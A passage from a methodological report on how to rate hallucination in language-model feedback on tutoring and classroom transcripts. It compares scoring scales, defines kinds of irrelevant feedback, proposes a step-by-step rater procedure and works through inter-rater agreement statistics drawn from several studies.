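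However, a single score that combines the amount of hallucination with its harm is hard to interpret. A 2 can mean one damaging error in a long and otherwise accurate comment, or a comment that is nearly half false. On a strict reading, a comment full of harmless inventions can't score below 3, because both lower levels require harm. Harm also needs a different criterion when the text assesses a person. The "reader's experience" matters for a hotel description, but a supervisor can be happy with a false evaluation that harms the tutor. A better criterion would be whether the error could change the score, the advice or a decision about the person. The study of psychosis interviews used a similar criterion when it counted the reports in which invented content had affected the score.

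Jing and colleagues also tested how the score falls as errors accumulate. They took 51 five-sentence summaries of conversations between travellers and support agents, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to alter between one and five sentences in each. In one set, GPT-4o changed a fact in each altered sentence so that it contradicted the original. In the other, it added unrelated information, such as a remark that a charge was roughly the price of a new iPhone 14. GPT-4 then scored the summaries using a prompt that contained the rubric.

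| Altered sentences out of five | Mean score, contradictions | Mean score, additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 1 | 3.23 | 4.13 |
| 2 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.29 |

The first contradiction lowered the score by 1.67 points and the second by 0.97, but the last three lowered it by only about 0.40 each. If the score had fallen in proportion to the share of false sentences, each contradiction would have lowered it by about 0.77. The steep early drop is reasonable for a rubric in which one harmful error is enough for a 2, but it makes averages hard to interpret. The average is 2.98 for a pair of summaries in which one has no contradictions and the other has five, and 3.23 for a pair with one contradiction each. A mean of about 3 can therefore come from a system that fails completely half the time or from one that makes a single error every time.

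When few sentences contain errors, additions lower the score less than contradictions do, as Jing and colleagues intended when they designed level 3 for unconfirmed but harmless content. But when all five sentences had additions, GPT-4 gave an average of 1.29, and the study treated 1 as the right score. An added comparison with the price of a phone would hardly harm a traveller, so the rubric's wording arguably called for a 3. The score also depends on which model applies the rubric. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, gave an average of 4.65 to summaries in which every sentence contradicted the original.

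Scores from specialised programs can look like a coder's scores but mean something different. Jing and colleagues also used HHEM, a small model from the company Vectara that outputs a number between 0 (the source contradicts the text) and 1 (the source supports it). They describe this number as probabilistic and stretched it to the range from 1 to 5 for comparison. As a probability, 0.5 means that the text is as likely to be consistent with the source as not. Han and colleagues' 0.5 means that a comment is partly false, and a coder can be completely certain of that.

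None of these scales measures how serious a text's omissions are. Adhikary and colleagues report that in at least one case a model failed to identify a risk of suicide. A summary with that omission could still receive the best level for hallucination.

### Should the label simply be yes or no?

Reiter argues that treating hallucination as a yes-or-no property is too simple for real use, because hallucinations vary in severity and because a statement can be literally true and still mislead. For example, a basketball report says that Marc Gasol scored 18 points, "leading the Grizzlies", and that Isaiah Thomas added 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would count any statement that leads the reader to a false belief as a hallucination. Han and colleagues' coder applied the same principle to the comment about negative self-talk.

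Reiter's third reason is that many cases are borderline. Readers disagreed about a sentence on a team's "frontcourt" because some took the word to mean two players and others three. It is also unclear whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close". Feedback on tutoring often uses such words. For example, a comment might say that the tutor gave the student "plenty of time", but the phrase has no exact definition, so even a perfect recording may not settle whether the comment is true.

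Of these three reasons, only severity clearly calls for more than two labels. A yes-or-no rule can include misleading statements if its definition covers them. Borderline cases occur on every scale, and extra levels can make them more common because a five-level scale has four boundaries for raters to dispute instead of one.

A yes-or-no label is also simple to explain and leads directly to a decision. A school that withholds any comment containing a false claim about a tutor doesn't need to know how many claims are false. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, chose such labels for replies from mental health chatbots to detect errors that threaten users' safety. Three people from different groups, such as clinicians, patients and carers, had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The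 researchers found hallucinations in 87 of 4,418 replies, or about 2%. The labels concern whether the replies were true and appropriate, because there was no transcript to compare them with.

Hussain and colleagues also had language models rate the severity of hallucination from 1 to 10. To compare these ratings with the human labels, they converted them to yes or no, trying every cut-off from 2 to 9. The best cut-off was 2, so nearly the whole scale led to the same decision. The problem is worse for prompts that ask for a number from 0 to 100, unless they explain what separates, say, 60 from 70.

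Annotators can still disagree when the labels are yes-or-no. Hussain and colleagues compared individual annotators with the final labels using F1, which is 1 if a person finds every fault and raises no false alarms. The average F1 was 0.536, even after the researchers excluded everyone who scored below 0.2.

A yes-or-no rule also has to specify which errors count, and the any-error rule is only one option. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) uses 827 Arabic questions to test whether models state false things about the world. Human annotators labeled the answers of 17 models. If the main answer is correct but the model adds something inaccurate, they label it "no hallucination" and record the inaccurate passage separately. They give cautious answers the same label. Under the any-error rule, a correct answer with a false detail would count as a hallucination.

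The choice has a modest effect on that test. The published table lists rates of partial hallucination from 0.00 to 0.04 under a percent sign, but one answer out of 827 is 0.12%, so the figures must be proportions, equivalent to 0% to 4%. Claude Opus has a rate of 0.03, so counting these answers as hallucinated would raise its rate of factual hallucination from 33% to about 36%. The effect could be much larger for feedback on a transcript. The prompt in *HalluScore* asked for short answers without details, and the average length ranged from 5 to 25 words. Models that wrote longer answers tended to produce more partial hallucinations, and feedback on a lesson is usually several sentences long.

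Feedback also often lacks a main answer. If it contains a score, a rater could treat the score as the main answer and the explanation as detail. A correct score with an invented reason would then count as not hallucinated, which is unhelpful to a tutor who wants to learn from the reason. The fractions comment has no score, and none of its four statements is more central than the others, so someone would have to choose a main point before a rater could apply this rule. The exception for cautious answers is also risky for feedback. A model could avoid the label by writing that the student "may have been frustrated", without any more evidence of frustration in the transcript.

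### Asking readers what they noticed

Müller and colleagues' System Hallucination Scale (SHS) instead measures how reliable a model seemed to users after they have used it. Users rate ten statements, two for each of five topics, from strongly disagree (-2) to strongly agree (+2). The statements are shortened here.

| Topic | Favourable statement | Unfavourable statement |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The response was reliable | The model often produced false information |
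| Sources | Sources were easy to find and verify | The model often omitted or invented sources |
| Logic | The reasoning was structured and supported by facts | The reasoning had unfounded or illogical steps |
| Deceptiveness | False information was easy to recognise | The model presented false information confidently and misleadingly |
| Response to guidance | I could get more accurate answers when needed | The model ignored my instructions and kept producing false information |

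The score for a topic is (*p* − *n*)/4, where *p* is the rating of the favourable statement and *n* is the rating of the unfavourable one. It runs from -1 to +1, and the overall score is the average of the five topic scores. A user who agrees that the response was reliable (+1) and disagrees that the model often produced false information (-1) gives a score of 0.5 for factual accuracy. A second formula, (*p* + *n*)/4, checks whether the two ratings are consistent. If the user agrees with both statements, the topic score is 0 and the consistency figure is 0.5. A consistency figure above 0.25 or below -0.25 may indicate confusion or mixed impressions.

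In the study, 193 people each tried two of five commercial chatbots and completed a questionnaire about each, for a total of 386. They asked each chatbot questions from fields they knew well and trick questions about people or events that did not exist. The average overall score was 0.24, with 0.34 for factual accuracy and 0.09 for deceptiveness. In 43.8% of the questionnaires, users agreed that the model had presented false information confidently and misleadingly, but in 22.8% they agreed that it had produced false information frequently. A count of errors would not pick up this difference. Because the trick questions were meant to provoke hallucinations, the scores do not show how reliable the chatbots seem in ordinary use.

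Müller and colleagues stress that the scale measures perceived reliability and that nobody has yet compared its scores with actual errors. Users can report only the errors they notice, so the tutor in the fractions session might give a much lower score than a supervisor who had read only the feedback, and both scores would correctly record what each person perceived. The questionnaire also covers a whole session of use, so it can't score the fractions comment on its own.

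### Choosing a scale

The table shows how the other scales treat the two comments, with the ten-claim comment in its harmless and damaging versions.

| Scale | Best possible result | Fractions comment | One harmless error in ten claims | One damaging error in ten claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Han and colleagues' code | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of checkable claims | 0 | 2/3 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
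| Share of all statements | 0 | 2/4 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Adhikary and colleagues' levels | 2 | Probably 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Jing and colleagues' rubric | 5 | 1 or 2 | 4 | 2 |
| *HalluScore* rule | No hallucination | Unclear | No hallucination, if the main point is right | No hallucination, if the main point is right |

The any-error rule suits decisions about whether to release a comment, especially when a false statement could affect someone's pay or qualifications. The share of hallucinated claims is better for comparing models that write comments of different lengths, as long as researchers split every model's text into claims by the same rules and publish the number of claims along with the share.

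A three-level scale is useful for a quick review by people who don't have time to check every claim, as long as the results give the number of comments at each level. A questionnaire such as the SHS is appropriate for finding out whether tutors or supervisors trust the feedback, but it can't replace comparing the feedback with the transcript.

When an assessment has consequences for the person assessed, it is most useful to label each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and to note separately whether an error could change the score or the advice. This takes longer than choosing a level, but it keeps a record of the individual claims, which nobody can recover from a score such as 0.5 or 3. Anyone can later use that record to work out whether the comment contains an error, whether it is mixed, what share is false and how many of the errors matter.

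## When is feedback unrelated to the transcript, and is that hallucination?

A rater can label a claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported only if it is a claim about the session. Some feedback has little or no connection with what happened there. Researchers call it unrelated or irrelevant, but these words cover at least five different faults:

- describing an event that never happened;
- judging how someone responded to a situation that never arose;
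- treating words from the model's own instructions as part of the transcript;
- giving advice that would fit any session;
- making a true comment under the wrong rubric item.

An invented event is a hallucination under every common definition. For the other faults, the answer depends on whether the definition includes irrelevance and on whether a rater judges what a comment implies as well as what it states.

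### Does irrelevance count?

Citing Ji and colleagues' survey, Han and colleagues define hallucination broadly to include irrelevant responses, along with fabricated facts and illogical statements. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on extended exchanges with language models, also treats irrelevant suggestions in feedback as a lack of faithfulness, because they can mislead or confuse learners.

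*FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition. It checks only whether a call-centre conversation supports the statements that language models make about it, and treats whether a statement answers the user's question as a separate matter.

The two definitions overlap because "irrelevant" can mean irrelevant to the session or irrelevant to the task. A comment on how a tutor used diagrams is irrelevant to a session without diagrams, and the transcript doesn't support it, so it is a hallucination under both definitions. The definitions differ mainly on true comments that don't address the rubric item and on advice that makes no claim. The examples below are invented comments on the fractions session, in which the tutor asked what size pieces they needed and ended with "You kept at it."

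| Fault | Example | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented event | "The tutor explained what a denominator is." | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| No occasion | "The tutor did not respond to the student's negative self-talk." | Hallucination if implications count | Hallucination |
| Instructions taken for transcript | "The tutor said, 'Praises effort.'" (the name of a rubric item) | Hallucination | Hallucination |
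| Generic advice | "Ask open questions." | Not a hallucination | Unclear |
| Wrong rubric item | Under praise: "The tutor asked what size pieces they needed." | Not a hallucination | Hallucination if relevance to the rubric counts |

### The voicemail

Shin and colleagues, who work for the call-centre software company Cresta, give an example of an invented event. A model had to say what a customer had called about, but the conversation consisted only of a voicemail. The model answered "the management system". The published conversation is synthetic, but it reproduces a pattern that the researchers describe as typical. They suggest that voicemails are unlike most of the text in the models' training data.

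The question may also have contributed. Asking what the customer called about assumes that a customer called, so a model that accepts the assumption has to give a reason for the call. Similarly, a model asked for a weakness in every tutoring session must either find one or reject the request.

### A response to something that never happened

GPT-3.5 remarked that a tutor had not responded to negative self-talk, when there had been no negative self-talk. This remark is harder to classify because it was literally true. Han and colleagues' coder labelled it a hallucination because it implied that the self-talk had occurred.

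The coder's reading is better for feedback about a person, because a supervisor would take the remark as a criticism. An evaluation has to state which reading it uses, since the choice can change the results completely. Suppose students talk negatively about themselves in one session out of ten, and a model makes this remark about each of the other nine. A rater who reads the remark literally will find no hallucinations in those nine sessions, while one who counts what it implies will find nine. The model could avoid the problem by writing that the student did not engage in negative self-talk.

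A rater can test whether a comment is unrelated to the transcript by looking for the line where the situation it describes arises. When GPT-4 reported student errors that the human grader had not found, Kakarla and colleagues asked it to point out the passage with the error. In one case GPT-4 replied that the error was not explicitly mentioned, confirming that it had no specific error to cite.

### Instructions mistaken for the transcript

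A model receives its instructions and the transcript together as text, and it can confuse them. Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch (2023), in *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs*, found this in a system for assessing teachers of toddlers and preschool children. The system gave Meta's Llama 2 one utterance at a time and asked whether it showed a particular teaching behaviour. For preschool there were 11 behaviours, such as asking open-ended questions. The prompt gave the name of the behaviour and then the utterance, each in quotation marks.

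Llama 2 answered that the one-word utterance "Yes" showed all 11 behaviours. The researchers asked it to explain its answer about "self- and parallel talk", in which teachers describe aloud what they or the children are doing. Llama 2 replied that the sentence "perform self- and parallel talk" was a teaching strategy that could help children develop. It had apparently mistaken the name of the behaviour for the teacher's words, and perhaps the teacher's "Yes" for an answer to the question.

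The explanation is a hallucination if the source is the transcript, because nobody in the classroom said that sentence. But the phrase did appear in the model's input. A rater using a definition that compares feedback with the whole input, such as Bang and colleagues' definition of intrinsic hallucination, could find the phrase and wrongly conclude that the input supports the explanation. An evaluation should therefore name the transcript as the source and exclude the instructions. The answer "Yes" without an explanation is a wrong score, not a hallucinated statement.

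This fault is easy to miss in longer feedback because rubric wording sounds appropriate in an assessment. Similarly, Llama 3.3 took claims of distress from the scoring guidance for psychosis interviews.

Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch also use "hallucination" for two other faults. One is false statements about an utterance, such as a claim that a line about the big bad wolf contained two subordinate clauses. The other is exaggeration. For example, Llama 2 judged that the sentence fragment "Write your own name on" helped children make connections, because writing their names could develop a sense of identity. Under the definitions used here, this is a misapplied rubric, because the utterance is real but the model overrated it. The researchers read the model's responses for 100 utterances but did not count how often each fault occurred.

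### Advice and explanations that fit any session

"Ask open questions" makes no claim about the session, unlike advice to "start" asking them, so the transcript can't contradict it.

Generic feedback can also look specific because it includes a quotation. Llama 2 wrote that the question "What are we talking about this week?" encourages critical thinking and leads children to use what they already know. Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch call this explanation useful, but most of it would fit almost any question a teacher could ask. A reader can test for this by attaching the comment to a different session. If it seems just as appropriate there, the teacher learns little from it about their own lesson, even if nothing in it is false.

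### Wang and Demszky's separate ratings

Wang and Demszky show how much of a model's feedback can be faithful to a transcript and still be irrelevant or uninformative. They used transcripts from the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness, a collection of 1,660 mathematics lessons that 317 American teachers gave to fourth and fifth graders between 2010 and 2013. Each lesson lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Trained observers had already scored videos of the lessons with two instruments:

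- The Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) covers teaching in general. The study used its items on positive climate, behaviour management and instructional dialogue, which observers score from 1 to 7 for each 15-minute segment.
- The Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI) covers the mathematics. The study used its items on explanations, dealing with student errors, imprecise language, and students' questioning and reasoning. Observers score them from 1 to 3 for each 7.5-minute segment.

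ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, scored segments on these items, picked out good and bad examples of each, and suggested how the teacher could get students to reason more. It received no worked examples. The researchers used only transcripts in which few of the students' turns were inaudible, because the model tended to read too much into inaudible turns.

The scores from the first task were partly unrelated to the lessons. For dealing with student errors, the observers gave 71% of segments the lowest score, while ChatGPT gave 71% the highest. For positive climate, ChatGPT gave 86% of segments a 6. Wang and Demszky concluded that the scores depended on the item's description and not on evidence in the transcript.

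For the other two tasks, they recruited two mathematics teachers. One had decades of experience as an instructional coach, and the other had taught for six years in public schools with many low-income students. They divided the comments equally, apart from a fifth that both rated, on which their agreement was low. They answered yes, somewhat or no to three questions about each good or bad example:

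- Is it *faithful*, meaning that it interprets the events in the transcript accurately?
- Is it *relevant* to the item that the model was asked about?
- Is it *insightful*, meaning that it goes beyond restating what happened?

The teachers rated 216 comments on CLASS items and 288 on MQI items. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Question | CLASS: no | CLASS: somewhat | CLASS: yes | MQI: no | MQI: somewhat | MQI: yes |
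|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful? | 22% | 14% | 64% | 29% | 11% | 61% |
| Relevant? | 35% | 18% | 47% | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| Insightful? | 51% | 22% | 27% | 71% | 17% | 12% |

Unfaithful comments were common, irrelevant ones were more common, and most comments gave the teacher little insight. All three ratings were worse for MQI, which requires more knowledge of how to teach mathematics. GPT-3.5 is old, so these percentages don't describe current models.

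A single hallucination rate that counted both unfaithful and irrelevant comments would have been much higher than Wang and Demszky's rate for unfaithful comments alone. On CLASS items, 22% of comments were unfaithful and 35% were irrelevant, so between 35% and 57% had at least one of these faults, depending on how many had both. On MQI items, 29% were unfaithful and 55% were irrelevant, which gives a range of 55% to 84%. Two studies could therefore judge every MQI comment the same way and still report hallucination rates as far apart as 29% and 84%.

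The separate percentages also don't show how many comments were good in every respect. That share is at most the share of insightful comments (27% for CLASS and 12% for MQI), but it could be much lower. Researchers could resolve this by publishing the number of comments with each combination of ratings.

The teachers rated the suggestions on whether they were easy to act on and whether they were new, instead of on insight. They rated 16% of the suggestions as unfaithful and another 13% as only somewhat faithful, but 82% as things the teacher already did. The prompt may have encouraged this repetition, because for every segment it included a statement that the transcript contained many short student responses and a request for five suggestions, however well the teacher was already drawing out students' reasoning.

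In one segment, a teacher asked the class to say what they should do first in a calculation "and why". ChatGPT quoted a later question from the same turn, "What are you doing first?", and suggested encouraging the student to explain their reasoning. One rater gave the suggestion high marks for relevance, faithfulness and practicality, but a low mark for novelty. A single score would not have shown that the teacher had already asked for a reason. A rater who followed Jia and colleagues might have called the suggestion unfaithful, since it could imply that the teacher hadn't asked.

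These faults need separate scores because they also have different remedies. A program could remove false statements by checking them against the transcript, but this would not catch a true comment under the wrong item. A clearer description of the item might prevent that mistake. To avoid recommending something the teacher already does, the model has to look for the practice in the transcript first. If developers see only one combined score, they can't tell which of these changes worked.

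### Claims that something did not happen

When feedback claims that something never happened in a transcript, a rater has to read the whole transcript to confirm the claim but can reject it at the first counterexample. A rater who gets tired and stops early will accept some false claims, so the measured rate of hallucination will be too low.

Whether a claim of absence is true also depends on how much of the session counts as the source. Wang and Demszky's MQI segments each covered about a seventh or an eighth of a lesson. "The teacher never asked for an explanation" could be true of a segment but false of the whole lesson. If a model was given only a segment, its feedback should include that fact, and a rater should check the claim against the same segment.

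Language models have particular difficulty noticing what is missing from a text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that they were poor at identifying omitted passages, but did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when models checked clinical notes against transcripts of consultations. The notes came in pairs that were identical except for an error in one. Eight versions of a model judge gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and chance would give 50%.

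Fox and colleagues detected more omissions by having a model list the facts in the transcript and check whether each one was in the note, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. The two best methods still found only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and they wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of sound notes. This is indirect evidence about feedback, because these judges looked for gaps in a note, whereas a model that comments on a tutor looks for gaps in the session. In both cases, though, a list gives the model specific items to check.

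Feedback on medical interviews is a more direct test. Holderried, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model–Powered Simulated Patient With Automated Feedback for History Taking*, had 106 medical students type questions to a patient played by GPT-4. Students had up to eight minutes to ask about symptoms, earlier illnesses, medication and other topics. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the conversation with a new prompt and a checklist, and it reported whether each topic had come up. They limited each request to eight topics because asking about all of them at once often produced scrambled or wrong answers.

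Every "no" on this checklist is a claim that something is absent from the conversation. A human rater completed the same checklist and agreed closely with GPT-4, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.832 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The conversations were easy to search because a typical one had 18 questions and answers and probably about 500 words. By comparison, Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch's preschool transcripts averaged almost 1,600 words for 15 minutes of class.

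Combining all the topics can also inflate kappa. Suppose a checklist has two topics, and two raters answer at random, each saying "yes" 95% of the time for one topic and 5% for the other. Their kappa is 0 for each topic but 0.81 for both together, because both raters say "yes" far more often for the same topic. This is less of a concern for the history-taking result, since agreement was also at least substantial on most individual topics.

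Agreement was lower, with a kappa below 0.6, on eight of the 42 topics, even after the researchers had re-examined the conflicting ratings and made corrections. Four of them show why:

| Topic | Came up, according to GPT-4 | Came up, according to the human | Kappa | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current weight | 79% | 29% | 0.20 | GPT-4 accepted any question about weight; the human required the actual weight |
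| Stomach or intestines | 69% | 18% | 0.15 | The topic overlapped with bowel movements |
| Metabolism | 8% | 14% | 0.47 | GPT-4 did not count questions about diabetes |
| Infections | 21% | 35% | 0.43 | The topic could mean recent infections or infectious diseases |

The human found the topic of infections in 35% of conversations and GPT-4 found it in 21%, so in at least 14% of conversations GPT-4 reported the topic missing when the human had found it. GPT-4 could then tell students who had asked about infections that they had not. For current weight, it made the opposite error and could tell students that they had covered the topic when the human thought they had not.

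Most of these disagreements seem to come from unclear definitions rather than invented events. A checklist makes it easier to verify a claim that something didn't happen, but only if it specifies what counts as it happening. "Did the tutor ask for an explanation?" is too vague unless raters know whether "How did you get that?" counts. A checklist also misses anything its designers left out, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't record how well someone handled a topic.

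When a study compares several models, raters can complete the checklist once for each transcript, noting the line number of every occurrence. They can then check each model's claims that something was absent against that record, without rereading the transcript.

### A procedure for raters

Before rating begins, the people running the evaluation should decide how much of the session is the source and what each checklist item means. The procedure below treats implications as claims and scores relevance separately from hallucination. A rater follows it for each statement in the feedback:

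1. **Look for a claim about the session.** If the statement neither makes nor implies one, mark it "no claim" and go to step 6.
2. **Check any quoted words.** If they appear only in the model's instructions, mark the claim as hallucinated and record where the words came from.
3. **Check the occasion.** If the claim judges a response to an error, a feeling or a remark, find the line where that situation arises. If there is none, mark "no occasion" and count the claim as hallucinated. A claim that merely reports that the situation did not arise goes to step 5.
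4. **Check claims that something happened.** Find the relevant lines and label the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
5. **Check claims that something did not happen.** Turn the claim into a yes-or-no question about whether it did, and search the whole source. A single occurrence contradicts the claim. If there is none, the transcript supports the claim, provided that the event would have been audible in what people said.
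6. **Rate relevance and novelty.** Decide whether the statement addresses the rubric item and whether it tells the person anything new, whatever label it received above.

Checking whether a situation arose before judging the tutor's response also separates an easier decision from a harder one. In *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues*, two researchers agreed on 96% of transcripts about whether the tutor had given praise, and on the same percentage about whether a student had made an error. When they agreed that the situation had arisen, they agreed about the quality of the praise 78% of the time and about the response to the error 72% of the time.

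Suppose a model had written, "The teacher never asked students for reasons," about the calculation lesson in Wang and Demszky's study. In step 5, the rater would check whether the teacher had asked for a reason and find the words "and why". The comment would be a hallucination because the transcript contradicts it, but it would still be relevant to a rubric item on student reasoning.

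## Do human raters agree on what is hallucinated?

A procedure for rating feedback is reliable only if two people who follow it give the same statements the same labels. Raters usually agree when they check a short answer against a reference that contains the correct one. They agree much less about comments on how someone taught or why a customer made a decision. Some of the disagreement comes from oversights and vague instructions, and better instructions reduce it. The rest persists even after careful raters discuss the same lines, because the words can be read in more than one way.

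### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters each code 100 comments as 0 (no hallucination), 0.5 (partly hallucinated) or 1 (wholly hallucinated). Each cell in this invented table gives the number of comments that received that pair of codes.

| | Rater B: 0 | Rater B: 0.5 | Rater B: 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: 0 | 60 | 8 | 2 | 70 |
| Rater A: 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Rater A: 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
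| Total | 67 | 21 | 12 | 100 |

The raters chose the same code for 60 + 10 + 6 = 76 comments, so their raw agreement is 76%. Much of this agreement could happen by chance, because both raters use 0 for about two thirds of the comments. If they assigned codes at random in the same proportions, both would choose 0 for 0.70 × 0.67 = 46.9% of comments, 0.5 for 4.2% and 1 for 1.2%. Chance agreement is therefore 52.3%.

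Cohen's kappa shows how far the raters got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement. It is the raw agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement:

κ = (0.76 − 0.523) / (1 − 0.523) ≈ 0.50

This version treats every disagreement as equally serious. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close. With linear weights, a disagreement of one level (0 against 0.5, or 0.5 against 1) counts half as much as a disagreement between 0 and 1. The table has 21 disagreements of one level and 3 of two levels, for a total of 21 × 0.5 + 3 = 13.5. Random coding would give 31.4, so the linear-weighted kappa is 1 − 13.5/31.4, or about 0.57. Quadratic weights count a one-level disagreement a quarter as much as a two-level one, which raises kappa to about 0.65. A published kappa for a three-level scale is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports which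 version it used.

Of the 24 disagreements, 21 involve the middle level, 0.5. At least one rater chose it for 31 comments, but both chose it for only 10. It borders on two other levels, while each end of the scale borders on one. A rater who overlooks the only false sentence in a comment will choose 0 instead of 0.5, and a rater who doesn't count a sensible suggestion as sound information may choose 1.

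Kappa also tends to be low when hallucinations are rare. Suppose two raters each flag 50 of 100 comments as hallucinated and agree on 90 of the 100. Chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.80. If each flags only 10 comments and they again agree on 90, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.44. The lower kappa reflects a real problem, because 85 of the 90 agreements are on comments that neither rater flagged, and the raters agree on only 5 of the 15 comments that either of them flagged.

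Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) encountered this effect in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*. Three of the researchers scored 360 pieces of feedback on students' descriptions of short computer programs, using five criteria with three levels each. On conversational tone, each pair of raters gave the same score at least 92% of the time, but their quadratic-weighted kappas were only 0.24 to 0.46 because almost all the feedback got the top score. On whether the feedback identified the student's errors, they gave the same score only 67–72% of the time, yet the kappas were 0.44 to 0.46. Someone who saw only the kappas might wrongly conclude that tone was harder to judge, a mistake that publishing the full table of ratings avoids.

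Chen and colleagues considered a four-level scale but settled on three levels because raters couldn't reliably distinguish four. Even so, every pair of raters differed by two points more often than by one when scoring whether the feedback properly acknowledged what the student got right. A 0 on this criterion covers praise for something the student didn't do, and a 2 requires specific, deserved praise, so raters who differed by two points may have disagreed about whether the student did what the feedback praised.

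### How well raters agree about feedback

Wang and Demszky reported low agreement between the two mathematics teachers who rated ChatGPT's comments on lessons. They did not have the teachers practise together or agree on standards, because they wanted each teacher's own impression. Kappa was 0.23 for faithfulness, 0.16 for relevance and 0.32 for insight. With quadratic weights, kappa for faithfulness was 0.36. They describe the 0.23 as linearly weighted, but calculating kappa from their published table of ratings gives 0.23 without weights and about 0.30 with linear weights.

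The percentages in that table are consistent with a set of 56 comments. At least one teacher answered "somewhat" to the question about faithfulness for 16 of these, but both did so for only one. The teachers also disagreed outright on 10 of the 56 comments, with one saying that the comment interpreted the lesson accurately and the other saying that it did not. Both teachers were experienced but had no shared instructions, so these figures don't show how well they could have agreed after training.

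Agreement was moderate in a study of feedback on students' answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions. Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, compared two people's yes-or-no judgments of 80 messages, some written by teachers and some by language models. One of the two was a graduate student with long teaching experience. The kappas were:

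- 0.53 for whether the message was relevant and free of incorrect statements;
- 0.53 for whether it correctly identified the student's error or misconception;
- 0.46 for whether it avoided revealing the answer;
- 0.35 for whether its suggestions would lead the student to the answer;
- 0.29 for whether its tone was positive.

The kappa for correctness comes closest to measuring agreement about hallucination, but it combines relevance, faithfulness to the student's answer and mathematical truth. Scarlatos and colleagues attribute the disagreements partly to mistakes on a difficult task and partly to subjective criteria such as tone. In a later study by the same group, Chen and colleagues found even less agreement. Two people scored 50 examples of what a tutor might say next, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.15.

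Experts differ about how well someone has taught even when no machine-written feedback is involved. *Towards evaluating teacher discourse without task-specific fine-tuning data* (Beigman Klebanov, Suhan and Mikeska, 2025) used transcripts of trainee teachers leading 20-minute discussions in a simulated classroom. Raters scored how well the teacher drew out contributions from every student and how well the teacher used the students' ideas, and they marked specific lines to justify their scores. The correlation between raters was 0.52 for drawing out contributions and 0.53 for using students' ideas.

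A correlation of 0.52 means that one rater's scores account for about 27% of the variation in the other's (0.52² ≈ 0.27). It is not equivalent to a kappa of 0.52, because two raters' scores can correlate perfectly without ever matching, as when one rater always scores exactly one point lower than the other. Given these figures, feedback that judges quality can't be expected to match every expert's opinion. If a model calls a tutor's use of student ideas "limited" and an expert disagrees, the model hasn't necessarily misread the transcript, since another expert might have agreed with it.

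Raters agree much more when they label short factual answers and have a reference to check them against. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), two people labelled 300 answers to general-knowledge questions and reached a kappa of 0.81. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked answers from 17 models against verified answers with supporting evidence, and their kappas ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across the models. The table compares these results with those for feedback and for customer calls.

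| What the raters judged | Study | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, with verified answers and evidence | *Halluscoring 2026* | 0.94–0.98 |
| Short factual answers, with a reference | *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* | 0.81 |
| Hallucination in feedback on student reports | Jia and colleagues | 0.69 |
| Interpretive claims about customer calls, with a guideline | Shin and colleagues | 0.58 |
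| Correctness of feedback on mathematics answers | Scarlatos and colleagues | 0.53 |
| Faithfulness of comments on lessons, without shared standards | Wang and Demszky | 0.23 |

The order of the rows is only a rough guide to difficulty, because the studies used different scales and training, and hallucinations were more common in some than in others, which affects kappa. The difference between the top and bottom rows is still large enough to matter. A rater with an answer key knows what counts as correct, but a rater of feedback on a lesson has to decide what the lesson shows before judging whether the comment agrees with it.

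### Interpretive claims about customer calls

Shin and colleagues tried to get raters to agree about interpretive claims. Their company, Cresta, sells a program that uses a language model to answer business questions about recorded conversations, such as why customers chose a particular plan. The model writes a one-sentence answer for each conversation, and this answer is often interpretive because customers seldom state their reasons in full.

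The researchers first generated answers to 17 questions from client companies for each of 30 conversations, which gave 510 claims. When two annotators labelled claims as factual or non-factual without guidance, kappa was only 0.28. They had different ideas of what "factual" meant for an interpretation. In this report's terms, the researchers were measuring faithfulness.

They then wrote a guideline with three principles: *decompose, decouple, detach*. Their main example is the claim that "the customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage". In the conversation, the customer confirms that there is a particular dentist the family wants to use, and later asks to go ahead with the change of plan. An annotator checks the claim as follows:

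1. **Decompose.** Split the claim into its smallest pieces of information: the customer, the plan, dentist coverage, "specific", "chose", and the link between the choice and the coverage.
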